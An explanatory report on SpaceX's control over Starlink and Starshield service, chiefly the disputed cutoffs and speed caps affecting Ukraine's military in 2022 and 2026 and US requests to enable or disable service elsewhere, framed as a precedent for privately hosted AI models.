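# Private control of satellite constellations as a precedent for privately controlled critical AI

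## How armies and governments came to depend on one company's satellites

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 to build rockets. Households, airlines and shipping lines use it, as do armies, border guards, disaster agencies and schools on remote islands. SpaceX makes and launches the satellites, manufactures the terminals customers use to connect, and operates the network. It can therefore change the network's settings at any time, including those that governments rely on.

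Engineers had proposed satellite internet for decades, but the cost of reaching orbit made it unprofitable. SpaceX's reusable rockets lowered that cost, and the company launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019. Within three years it had the largest constellation (a large group of satellites operated as one network) in low orbit, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Starlink's military value became clear after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian forces destroyed much of the country's ground communications, and Starlink kept Ukrainian units and essential services connected, as the Czech public television news channel ČT24 recounted in November 2026. The Ukrainian army now uses satellite links to coordinate units, share battlefield information and fly drones.

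### How a constellation delivers internet

Older communications satellites mostly sit in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, where they appear fixed in the sky. A few can cover most of the globe, but the distance adds about half a second to every exchange. Starlink satellites fly at 540 to 570 kilometres. *A Comparative Simulation Study of Satellite Networks* (Bonora, Giordani and Zorzi, 2026) puts their round trip at 25 to 35 milliseconds, short enough for a video call or for steering a drone by its camera. But each satellite covers only a small part of the Earth and moves at about 7.5 kilometres per second, so it crosses a user's sky in minutes. The operator needs thousands of satellites to keep one always in view, and has to keep launching replacements because each has a useful life of three to five years, according to SpaceX.

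Customers connect through a user terminal, a flat panel containing a phased-array antenna. This antenna is a grid of small elements whose combined signal forms a beam that the terminal steers electronically, without moving parts. The terminal points the beam at a passing satellite and switches to the next one as the first moves away. The satellite relays the customer's data to a ground station connected to the internet, and the reply returns by the same route. Over an ocean or near the poles, there may be no ground station within reach, so satellites pass the data to one another by laser until one has a ground station below it. SpaceX counted more than 23,000 of these lasers in March 2026. The lasers let an army use the service in a country that has no ground station, so an enemy has none to bomb there. For the same reason, that country's government may have no facility on its soil through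 which it could keep the service running if the operator stopped it.

The network tolerates damage well. Bonora and colleagues simulated the loss of part of the Starlink fleet through jamming, cyberattack or restrictions imposed by the operator, and found that capacity per user fell by at most 15 per cent. That result applies better to jamming than to restrictions by the operator, because the operator can refuse a customer's terminals, which cuts that customer's capacity to zero without switching off any satellites.

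### The operator's means of control

SpaceX controls access to Starlink first through the customer's account. It sells the service in "service lines", each normally assigned to one terminal or group of terminals under a subscription plan. The terminals are proprietary devices made only for Starlink. If SpaceX suspends an account, the owner keeps the terminal but can no longer connect.

Ordinarily a paid-up terminal works until the company blocks it, but under an approved list, or whitelist, no terminal in the territory works until someone registers it. Ukraine adopted this system at the start of February 2026, after Russian forces had fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones. The cabinet resolved that only verified terminals would keep working, the Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. Owners submitted the kit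 number from the box, the terminal's identifier and their account number, according to the ministry's instructions in *Countering russian drones*. Military units used a separate secure channel and did not have to disclose account details, The Record reported. On 5 February SpaceX cut the signal to terminals not registered in Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute on eastern Europe, found that the cutoff worsened Russian units' communications and caused Ukrainian forces no serious trouble. The block was reversible, and the ministry told owners that a terminal left in a warehouse and missed by the deadline would start working once it was on the list.

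Geofencing means using software to limit where a terminal will work. Each satellite serves the ground through narrow beams, so the network has to know roughly where a terminal is to reach it. The operator can therefore refuse service in one region while the same satellites serve a neighboring one. ČT24 reported that Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian government on military technology, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that Starlink does not work over Russian territory. Such a boundary does not follow a moving front line unless the operator redraws it.

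The operator can also limit how fast a terminal may move. SpaceX says its consumer terminals support use in motion at up to 100 miles (161 kilometres) per hour. Speed roughly indicates what is carrying a terminal, because many military drones fly faster than this and lorries and patrol boats do not. When SpaceX acted against the Russian drones early in 2026, users in Ukraine began to see warnings that their terminals were moving too fast, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. *Starlink registration*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net, reports the defence ministry as saying that even authorised terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. In November 2026 Ukraine reported that a cutoff at 161 kilometres per hour had left its interceptor drones unable to chase Russian drones flying at nearly twice that speed. SpaceX denied imposing any restriction.

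The operator can apply all these measures remotely to one device, one customer or one province, and lift them within hours. How much a user should fear them depends largely on procedure. A discretionary cutoff is a refusal, restriction or shutdown of service that the provider can decide alone, without a prior rule, notice or appeal. With Ukraine's whitelist, by contrast, a government made and published the rule, and owners had a way to get a blocked terminal reconnected. SpaceX carried it out with the same kind of technical control that a discretionary cutoff would use.

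### Starlink and Starshield

SpaceX sells a second service, Starshield, to government and military customers. The company describes it as a secure, dedicated network for national security work, used to observe the Earth, carry communications, and host a government's own sensors on SpaceX satellites. Its encryption is stronger than Starlink's. Starlink's commercial terms of service forbid military end users, as FedScoop's *As Trump and Elon feud, government demand for Starlink grows* noted in July 2025.

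Starshield and Starlink share most of their infrastructure. ČT24 reports that Starshield has hundreds of satellites (the exact number is secret) and Starlink has about 11,000. Starshield satellites carry the same laser equipment as the newer Starlink ones, so a Starshield satellite that collects intelligence while out of reach of a secure government ground station can send the data by laser through the Starlink network. Some government users connect through modified Starlink antennas. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the two services to mobile phone brands that use the same masts.

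"Dedicated" therefore accurately describes the satellites that carry government sensors, but it is misleading for the communications service, which runs largely over commercial satellites. This difference affects who is in control. Musk has said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide whether to restrict it, while Starlink belongs to SpaceX and is not for offensive use. Even if he is right about legal authority, SpaceX still operates the network that both services run on. The two services' customers also overlap. Ukrainian units registered Starlink terminals through a military channel in February 2026, and the restrictions that Kyiv complained of that autumn concerned Starshield.

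### Scale, government users and ownership

At the end of September 2026, Starlink had about 11,100 satellites in orbit and 13.6 million consumer subscribers in 174 countries or markets (Keith, 2026, *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*). Six months earlier, when it had about 9,600 satellites, SpaceX said it operated roughly 75 per cent of all active manoeuvrable satellites. The only European low-orbit network in commercial service has about 650. SpaceX also controls much of the access to orbit. Its Falcon rockets carried over 80 per cent of all mass launched in 2025, Starlink missions took up about 79 per cent of Falcon 9 launches in 2026, and several competing spacecraft companies heard that launches were booked until 2028 or 2029 (Keith, 2026, *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right*).

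The United States is the largest government customer, though Ukraine's armed forces are the best-known government user. Federal agencies accounted for one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of roughly $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The federal payments cover launches as well as satellite service. Total revenue includes Musk's AI and social media businesses, so the federal share of the space business alone was probably higher. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has a classified contract with SpaceX worth $1.8 billion. On the civilian side, FedScoop found Starlink at Antarctic research stations, at remote posts of Customs and Border Protection, on Alaska's state ferries and in emergency call centres that wanted a backup line. SpaceX names the governments of the Philippines,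 Jamaica and Ecuador among its customers.

Much of this dependence grew without anyone deciding on it. Most of the federal agencies that FedScoop examined bought the service through resellers, each for its own purpose. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told the outlet that procurement officers often do not understand what they are buying because SpaceX discloses too little about what the network can do. SpaceX describes a similar pattern among its business customers, who often take Starlink as a backup and later make it their main connection. It says that no business customer worth more than $750,000 a year has chosen to leave since 2023, although all are free to cancel at any time. A company selling shares has reason to present this as proof of quality, and it may well be, but customers would also be expected to stay if they had no comparable alternative.

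Musk controls SpaceX. He held 85.1 per cent of the votes at the time of its May 2026 filing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His power comes from a class of shares with ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public in June carry one. SpaceX told buyers that he would still control shareholder votes after the sale. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and because he controls those votes, Fortune (2026) observed, he cannot be removed without his consent. Governments can put pressure on SpaceX as customers and regulators, but its other shareholders cannot overrule Musk on whether a given army gets service.

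### Buying a weapon and subscribing to a service

An army that buys a howitzer controls it from the day of delivery. The seller keeps some influence, because guns need spare parts and ammunition, and the seller's government may attach conditions to their use. But that influence works slowly, so a manufacturer that falls out with its customer cannot immediately disable a gun already in the field.

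A Starlink customer owns the terminal but subscribes to the service it needs to work. SpaceX can change that service on any day, and the customer may find out only when a link drops in the middle of an operation. A contract can limit what the company may do. ČT24 quoted Alex Crowther, a professor at Florida International University, as saying that a foreign buyer's contract with an American company usually states who may switch a system off and in what circumstances, but that nobody now knows the rules in Ukraine's case. Even a clear contract mostly gives the buyer a claim to pursue afterwards, which is little help to a unit that has lost its connection. The arrangement also has advantages for the buyer. The company replaces and improves the satellites at its own expense, and it can disable equipment obtained by unauthorized users. An army can fire a howitzer it has captured, but the terminals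 on Russian drones stopped working once SpaceX and Kyiv acted together.

Developers sell most of the strongest artificial intelligence models in this second way. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that specialised chips use to turn a request into an answer. The developer keeps the parameters on servers that it owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API) that connects the model to their own software, and receive only the answers. SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, sells its Grok models by subscription and through an API, with a separate offering for governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide their leading models in much the same way. The developer can close an account, refuse whole categories of request, exclude a country or replace the model with a different version, all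 without access to the customer's premises. Open-weight models are the exception. They are closer to the howitzer, because the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the developer's consent.

Starlink has operated on these terms through more than four years of war, and the disputes over it have left a public record of service granted, refused and restricted. Armies and ministries are now beginning to depend on AI models that a few companies host and can withdraw. The lessons of Starlink for AI controlled in the same way depend first on who decided, in the known cases, that a user should lose service.

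## Ukraine in 2022 and 2026: who decided to restrict the service

Musk has said that in September 2022 he refused to switch on Starlink for a Ukrainian attack near Sevastopol. Reuters later reported that he ordered a shutdown around Kherson the same month, which SpaceX disputes. In October 2026, fast-moving Ukrainian drones lost their Starshield connection. Musk said the US government decided such limits, while members of that government attributed them to SpaceX.

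### The refusal near Sevastopol

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to activate Starlink near Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, to support an attack on the fleet. Sevastopol is in Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. Musk refused the request. He argued that agreeing could make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, according to National Herald's *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of breaching Starlink rules as dispute deepens*.

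Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first gave a more damaging account, in which Musk switched off existing coverage. Isaacson then corrected it to say that SpaceX had not enabled coverage in the area. On the corrected account, SpaceX declined to extend its service to a new area, which suppliers are ordinarily free to do, and did not withdraw service that Ukraine already had. In both accounts, Musk alone decided whether the attackers would have the link they had asked for.

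Musk's fear of escalation was reasonable. Russia has nuclear weapons and treats Crimea as its own territory. If SpaceX had agreed, an American company would knowingly have supplied communications for an attack on the Russian navy at the request of a foreign government. Russia might have retaliated against the satellites or the United States. The Biden administration was withholding longer-range missiles from Ukraine at the time because it feared a wider war. On this view, a company that refuses such a request leaves a decision about war to governments instead of making it for them by agreeing.

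But a refusal also affected the war. Musk weighed the risk himself, and Ukraine had no procedure for contesting his answer. This is an example of state-like power, the ability to make binding decisions normally reserved for governments, such as whether a military operation can proceed. In 2022 Musk also proposed a peace plan that included recognising Crimea as part of Russia and holding supervised votes in the occupied territories. Ukrainian officials objected that it favoured Moscow. Nothing shows that his views on the war influenced his refusal, but unlike a defence minister with the same views, he did not have to answer to a parliament or a president for the decision.

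### The reported shutdown around Kherson

Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025, which Deccan Herald carried as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the command said that Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region north of the Black Sea that Ukraine was trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost service in an area that included the town of Beryslav.

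Musk's argument about Sevastopol does not transfer easily to this case, because SpaceX would have been withdrawing working service in the middle of an offensive rather than declining to join a new attack. It would have cut off soldiers who had planned on having communications, on land that most states recognise as Ukrainian. Someone worried about nuclear war might still have wanted to slow a Ukrainian advance that threatened to rout Russian forces. But that would mean deciding how quickly Ukraine should recover its own territory, which is much further from a supplier's ordinary business than refusing to support a naval attack.

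The Kherson report is credible because it draws on three sources with knowledge of the order, but they are anonymous and Musk has not confirmed their account. National Herald noted that SpaceX disputed the account without specifying which details it considered inaccurate. The evidence that Musk personally controlled the service is therefore stronger for Sevastopol, where it comes from his own words. If the Kherson report is right, it is the clearest known example of a discretionary cutoff, in which one executive gave the order with no published rule and no appeal.

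### From company policy to a Pentagon contract

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for certain offensive purposes, including drone attacks. A customer can plan around a general restriction like this more easily than around a decision about one operation. But SpaceX still made the choice itself, while the US government was arming Ukraine.

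That conflict drew the attention of Congress. In 2023, Jeanne Shaheen, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined other senators in questioning the Pentagon about reports of the company's role, according to International Business Times' *Senate Democrats Order Elon Musk to Preserve Starlink Records*. The Pentagon also contracted for the military version of the service. Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026) dates the contract to 1 September 2023, citing a report by the research institute RAND.

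Shaheen and a fellow Democrat, Chris Coons, later explained the purchase in a letter to Musk, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) published. They wrote that Starshield was partly meant to meet the military's need for more reliable communications under government control. They cited the restrictions near Crimea as an example of the risk of relying on a network whose availability one executive could control. With the Pentagon as the buyer, the US government was supposed to make the decisions about Ukraine's use of the service.

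### The speed limit of October 2026

The restriction came during a quarrel between Washington and Kyiv. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries, because he blamed the strikes for high energy prices before the November midterm elections. The main events were these:

- 9 October: American and Ukrainian officials met in Miami. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy, told the Ukrainians that Washington was frustrated with the refinery strikes, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, which carried a Reuters report.
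- Night of 13 to 14 October: Starshield terminals on fast-moving objects lost their connection. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian government's technology adviser, reported a limit of 160 kilometres per hour. The armed forces had received no warning, according to Babel's *Flash”: “Starlink” has restricted the operation of the “military package*.
- 15 October: A person in Ukraine's defence ministry told Reuters that the terminals worked in motion again, but only up to about 160 kilometres per hour.
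- 22 October: Trump said that the problem was over. Ukrainian officials still reported limits the next day, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).
- 24 October: Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara announced that the limits had gone. The ministry's monitoring showed stable connections on objects moving faster than 400 kilometres per hour, as Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, reported.

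Ukrainian accounts of the first days differ on the speed at which users lost the link. Some soldiers told Babel that it happened at only 60 to 70 kilometres per hour. *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026), from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua, quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as giving a range of 130 to 161. Beskrestnov said that SpaceX fixed the outages that had accompanied the restriction but left the cap in place, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026). Some of the initial loss may therefore have been a mistake in carrying out the change, but the cap, which lasted more than a week, is harder to explain as a mistake.

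The cap hampered two kinds of Ukrainian drone in particular. Interceptors, which ram Russian attack drones in the air, can no longer catch the jet-powered version of the Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, if they lose their link at the speed needed to reach it. Strike drones use Starshield to reach depots, command posts and supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. Commanders described lost drones and disrupted missions.

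The resulting death toll is unknown. Shaheen and Coons counted nearly 4,000 Russian aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October, while the restriction was in place, but that figure does not show how many got through because of it. The senators also wrote that American diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv had struggled to reach shelters during the raids, so the restriction may have endangered citizens of the country buying the service.

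### A second disruption in November

On 12 November Zelensky said that the cap had returned. His post on X, reproduced in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026), described several days of "systematic speed restrictions" at 161 kilometres per hour along the whole front line and over Russian-occupied territory. He said the military had investigated and ruled out random errors. The next day Zelensky said SpaceX had told Kyiv that it had imposed no restrictions and that any trouble was technical, but he did not believe the company.

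The evidence for a second disruption is good, though most of it comes from Ukraine. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were in force. On 27 November two military sources told The Kyiv Independent that the cap applied only over occupied land (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). A letter to Musk from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the US House intelligence committee, partly supports these accounts. He wrote on 20 November that he understood SpaceX to have restored only some of Ukraine's service (Himes 2026).

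A fault would be unlikely to break connections only above 100 miles per hour and only on the Russian side of the front. To produce that pattern on purpose, someone has to combine the speed cap with geofencing. An old boundary or a wrongly assigned service plan might have a similar effect by accident. If so, SpaceX could show it by publishing its configuration records, which is one reason the senators asked it to preserve them.

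It is less clear whether the November cap was new. Khmara's ministry measured speeds above 400 kilometres per hour in October, so at least part of the restriction had ended. The cap over occupied land may have returned after a few weeks, or it may never have fully ended there. Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine* noted in early December that nobody had announced which.

The cap's location had political as well as military effects. Ukraine usually shoots down Russian drones over occupied territory, before they reach Kyiv-controlled land. Zelensky said Russian drones were hitting electrical substations because of the cap. He also objected, in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions hamper Ukraine's ability to defend energy infrastructure from Russian drones*, that a separate limit for the occupied regions amounted to partly recognising that they were not Ukrainian. Ukrainian military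 sources said that strike missions had suffered very heavy drone losses and that commanders had called some off. One of the affected models, the FP-2, can carry 200 kilograms of explosives up to 700 kilometres.

The governments still disagreed on 2 December. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in Brussels that his country could use the system, but with speed limits. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had personally checked the previous evening and it was working, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*. Both statements could be true, because a terminal with a speed limit works normally until it exceeds that limit.

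### The competing accounts of the October order

Reuters traced the order to the White House. Two US officials and one Western official said that Defense Department leaders had received a message that Starshield for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed. They did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official separately gave Reuters a second-hand account, saying that Kyiv had called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon on 14 and 15 October and had learned that the White House had made the decision.

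A few days later the Wall Street Journal, citing US officials and people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had given the order, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Korea Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026). Two sources told the Journal that Musk and Trump spoke by telephone soon after the slowdown became public, and one of them said that the two had also discussed it beforehand. Some US officials insisted that Musk had acted alone, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributed the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter. They said he first held numerous conversations with government officials and wanted clear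 answers about Trump's view. He also disliked the impression that his company was profiting from a longer war, according to a summary of the report on the Slovenian news site 24ur, *Za upočasnitvijo Starshielda naj bi stal Elon Musk*.

The Journal reports that after the slowdown became public, SpaceX representatives asked the White House to agree on a joint statement that the company and the administration had coordinated before Musk gave the order. UA.News' *Details Emerge on How Musk Restricted Starlink Services for Ukrainian Military* adds that the White House was meanwhile making informal inquiries into who was responsible. SpaceX may have been asking the administration to admit to coordination that had taken place, or seeking political cover because there had been none.

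Musk has given two public explanations. On 15 October he wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield systems, so it was up to the US military, and ultimately the president, to decide any limits on speed or use. On 24 October, the day Ukraine announced that service was back, he wrote that the Ukrainian military had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that the "loophole" had been closed the previous week. He continued to deny responsibility for the Starshield restrictions, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But the second does not explain why Starshield, the service Kyiv was complaining about, had slowed down.

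The loophole explanation has other problems. Musk did not say which clause Ukraine had violated or offer technical evidence. Beskrestnov replied that ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine had been limited to 70 to 90 kilometres per hour since February and did not work in Russia, so Ukraine could not have used them for medium- or long-range drone strikes (Pitsuriak, 2026, *Musk said that Ukraine allegedly violated the terms of use*). Musk also described Starlink as limited to "civilian or defensive use", but its usage policy is stricter. Under the policy Silverman quotes, Starlink is not designed or intended for offensive or defensive weapons. A speed cap is also a poor way to separate attack from defence, since it stopped the interceptors that protected Ukrainian cities.

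Members of the administration did not agree on an explanation. A senior US official told Reuters that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had. The White House called the episode a technical malfunction, according to Pitsuriak. Trump said he did not think he or Musk was responsible, and on 19 October he said he would like to find out who was. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the next day that Washington had given no order and changed nothing. He suggested that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, which Kyiv needed to meet. On 21 October Rubio said a president does not run a private company and cannot tell it what to do. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) described the result as a blame game among officials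 and their allies.

The accounts have different implications for who controls the service:

| Account | If it is right | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the White House gave the order (The Straits Times, from Reuters) | Washington used a supplier to put pressure on an ally | Who gave it, whether Trump knew, and how it reached SpaceX |
| Musk gave the order after talking to officials (The Korea Times, from the Wall Street Journal; CBS News) | A company's chief executive changed a service that the US government had bought for an ally | Whether Trump or any other official approved it |
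| The military or the president sets the limits (Musk, 15 October) | SpaceX was following its customer's instructions | Any instruction from the Pentagon, which denies giving one |
| SpaceX closed a loophole in Starlink (Musk, 24 October) | The company enforced its usage policy | The violation, and any connection with Starshield |
| SpaceX acted under its terms of service (Hegseth) | The Pentagon's contract leaves the supplier free to restrict Ukraine | The clause that allows it |
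| A technical fault (the White House in October, SpaceX in November) | Nobody decided to restrict the service | What the fault was, and why it produced a speed limit |

The Reuters and Journal reports are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest, because the Reuters sources did not say who had carried out the decision and the Journal's sources disagreed about how far Trump was involved. Someone in the White House could have passed on a wish to slow the service, and Musk could then have given the technical order. In that case, responsibility was shared and each side could truthfully deny part of it. Musk could also have acted unasked, on a guess about what Trump wanted. The published evidence does not show which happened.

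The Journal reported that Trump and Musk had both complained about the refinery strikes. The restriction began within days of the Miami meeting, and Beskrestnov said that the timing could not be a coincidence. US officials had also threatened to stop sharing intelligence on Russian missile launches. This evidence makes political pressure a plausible explanation, but it fits an order from the White House and an initiative by Musk equally well.

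### How the Starshield contract assigns control

Ukraine uses Starshield, the US government buys it, and SpaceX operates it. Primary Ignition, drawing on SpaceX's support pages, reports that government customers place task orders through the US Space Force's Commercial Satellite Communications Office, under a framework contract that doesn't fix the quantity or timing of purchases in advance. Ukraine is a beneficiary of this arrangement, so it has to take complaints about the service through Washington or rely on SpaceX's goodwill. In late October, Raufoglu of Radio Free Europe wrote that Kyiv had received no answers from the Pentagon or the company (*Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*).

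Primary Ignition goes further than the evidence in concluding that the contract places the power to restrict the service entirely within the executive branch. A procurement channel shows who can order and pay for a service, but not who may slow it down. That would depend on clauses about suspension, changes and notice, which none of the officials arguing about the contract has quoted in public.

Himes came closest to describing the contract's terms. He wrote that the US government buys the service from SpaceX under contract, and that the service's use of the commercial Starlink constellation does not authorise the company to change the service unilaterally. He distinguished this service from the systems that SpaceX develops and the government owns. If he is right, Musk's statement that the government owns and controls Starshield is not true of the communications service that Ukraine depends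 on. Himes may know the contract well, because his committee oversees intelligence spending, but he opposes the administration and quotes no clause in his letter.

Hegseth's position is difficult to reconcile with Himes's. If Hegseth is right, the Pentagon bought a military service that the seller may restrict without its customer's consent, and the contract did not fix the weakness it was meant to fix. If Himes is right and SpaceX acted alone, the company changed a service it had no right to change, and the Pentagon had grounds to object. Hegseth did not object publicly on those grounds. He said instead that the problem was terms that Kyiv had to meet.

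Rubio's statements add to the uncertainty. On 17 October he said that the Ukrainian terminals did not then have access to the military Starshield package, according to the h.ua digest. This could mean that someone had moved them to a different service plan. The cap matched the 100 miles per hour that SpaceX gives for its consumer terminals, but not the lower limit that Beskrestnov reported for ordinary terminals in Ukraine. In Mumbai on 21 October Rubio described Starshield as a separate defence product, according to Outlook India's *Starshield Row Returns*. Zelensky understood him to mean that Starshield was more firmly under US government control, and he recalled this assurance when the cap returned in November, the Associated Press' *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026) reported. But Reuters, in Arab News' *Democratic senators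 order Musk to preserve records over Ukraine Starlink access*, reported that Rubio said Ukraine's access was up to SpaceX and Musk.

SpaceX operates the network regardless of the contract's terms, so a change ordered by the Pentagon would look the same to Ukrainian users as one the company made on its own. Telling the two apart requires a record of who instructed whom.

### The congressional inquiries

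Members of Congress have been asking for that record since the restriction began. On 15 October Shaheen, the Republican Thom Tillis and other senators asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate. Four Democratic senators wrote to SpaceX on 19 October to ask how the company and the government divided authority over the service (Glenn, *Democratic Senators Demand Elon Musk Preserve SpaceX Records*). House members from Silicon Valley wrote to the White House chief of staff on 23 October. They argued that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions on its own or the president had restricted an ally's military communications, and that both possibilities were alarming (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also worried that foreign customers would conclude that American technology was unreliable or subject to arbitrary government interference.

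Shaheen and Coons made the most detailed request in a letter to Musk on 13 November. They asked SpaceX to preserve all records since 1 September about the service in Ukraine: contracts and task orders, legal analyses, communications with Trump and the Pentagon, and the network logs that would show who proposed, authorised and carried out each change. This included messages on personal devices and encrypted apps. They wanted written confirmation by 30 November that the records were safe, and answers by the same date on who had approved the restrictions and under what authority. They said the answers would help the committee decide whether legislation was needed.

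A week later Himes asked senior SpaceX officials to brief him in person. He wrote that his staff had requested a briefing several times and had received no substantive response. Until he had answers, he added, he would find it difficult to keep supporting funding for the government-owned systems that SpaceX is developing. Refusing to authorise spending could hurt the company more than a letter, but it would also delay systems that the US military wants. By early December lawmakers were asking the Pentagon to guarantee Ukraine's access.

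These are requests, and the Democrats who wrote the November letters could not issue subpoenas on their own. International Business Times expects SpaceX's role to be a major subject for them when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The logs and contracts could settle much of the dispute over who gave the order, but a conversation between Musk and Trump might have left no written record.

In September 2022 no US government contract covered the service that Ukraine wanted near Sevastopol, and Musk said that the decision to refuse it was his. In October 2026 there was a Pentagon contract, but nobody accepted responsibility for the restriction. The contract gave the US government a claim to decide, while SpaceX kept the practical ability to restrict the service, so each could say the other was responsible. Ukraine again had no warning and no way to appeal. When SpaceX lifted the speed limit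 on 24 October, Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump, without saying which of them had persuaded the company.

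## Starlink as an instrument of foreign policy in other countries

Well before the dispute over Ukraine's speed limit, two US administrations had asked SpaceX to switch Starlink on or off in other countries. Reuters reported the requests in October 2026, citing six anonymous former senior officials, and NDTV carried the report as *US Asked Musk For Years To Alter Starlink Service In Ukraine*. SpaceX has also opened service on its own initiative, benefited from US pressure on foreign regulators, and yielded to a Brazilian court.

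### American requests over Lebanon, Yemen and Iran

In October 2023 Israel was fighting Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in southern Lebanon. Intelligence officials told the White House that people linked to Hezbollah might have obtained Starlink terminals. Officials had the same concern in 2024 about the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group in Yemen that American aircraft were then bombing. In both cases the Biden administration shared its intelligence with SpaceX and asked the company to identify and shut off the terminals.

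The militants had obtained the terminals through intermediaries, so a subscriber's name was unlikely to reveal who was using the device. SpaceX needed US government intelligence to know which terminals to block, and the government needed SpaceX to disconnect them. US sanctions on both groups also gave SpaceX, as an American company, a legal reason to stop serving them. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a request that it disliked and was free to refuse.

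Protests broke out in Iran in September 2022 after the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested for not wearing her hijab properly. The Biden administration asked SpaceX to turn on Starlink in Iran, where the government forbids it, and helped move terminals into the country. The US Treasury also loosened its sanctions that month to let companies offer Iranians more communications services. The Trump administration held similar discussions with Musk after the US-Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, hoping to help anti-government protesters communicate.

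SpaceX met some of these requests, while the outcome of others is uncertain:

| Request | Administration | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expand service for Ukraine's armed forces, 2022 | Biden | SpaceX expanded it, but set limits of its own |
| Turn on service in Iran, 2022 | Biden | Musk said in December 2022 that nearly 100 terminals were active |
| Shut off terminals linked to Hezbollah (2023) and the Houthis (2024) | Biden | SpaceX deactivated at least some, according to two former officials |
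| Activate terminals in Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026 | Trump | Neither the administration nor SpaceX has confirmed it |

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US government had sent thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran. Starlink was working there in January, but that does not show whether SpaceX activated the terminals the government sent.

The former officials' account is limited as evidence because SpaceX did not respond to Reuters, and people who served in an administration may remember its dealings with a supplier as smoother than they were. The officials also described requests rather than orders. SpaceX told the Commerce Department in 2024 that it works closely with US agencies to support national security and foreign policy goals. That fits the officials' account, though a company applying for export permissions would be expected to say so.

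### Service during government blackouts

When protests spread in early 2026, Iran's government slowed or cut mobile data and disrupted international connections, a method that had worked in earlier unrest. This time some Iranians stayed online with Starlink terminals that smugglers had brought in over several years. Images and videos continued to reach foreign media, according to The Space Review's *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys*.

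Semafor's *Musk's Starlink increasingly vital to protests* (2026) reported that Musk made the service free for users in Iran that January, and did the same in Venezuela, where American attacks and a government crackdown had limited ordinary internet access. Free service matters in Iran partly because sanctions cut most Iranians off from international card payments, so even a person with a working terminal may have no safe way to pay for a subscription.

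These decisions are the best examples of SpaceX acting on its own, although it was not entirely separate from Washington. The United States was hostile to both governments, and the Trump administration was discussing Iranian access with Musk in the same period. There is no public evidence that the administration asked him to waive the fees.

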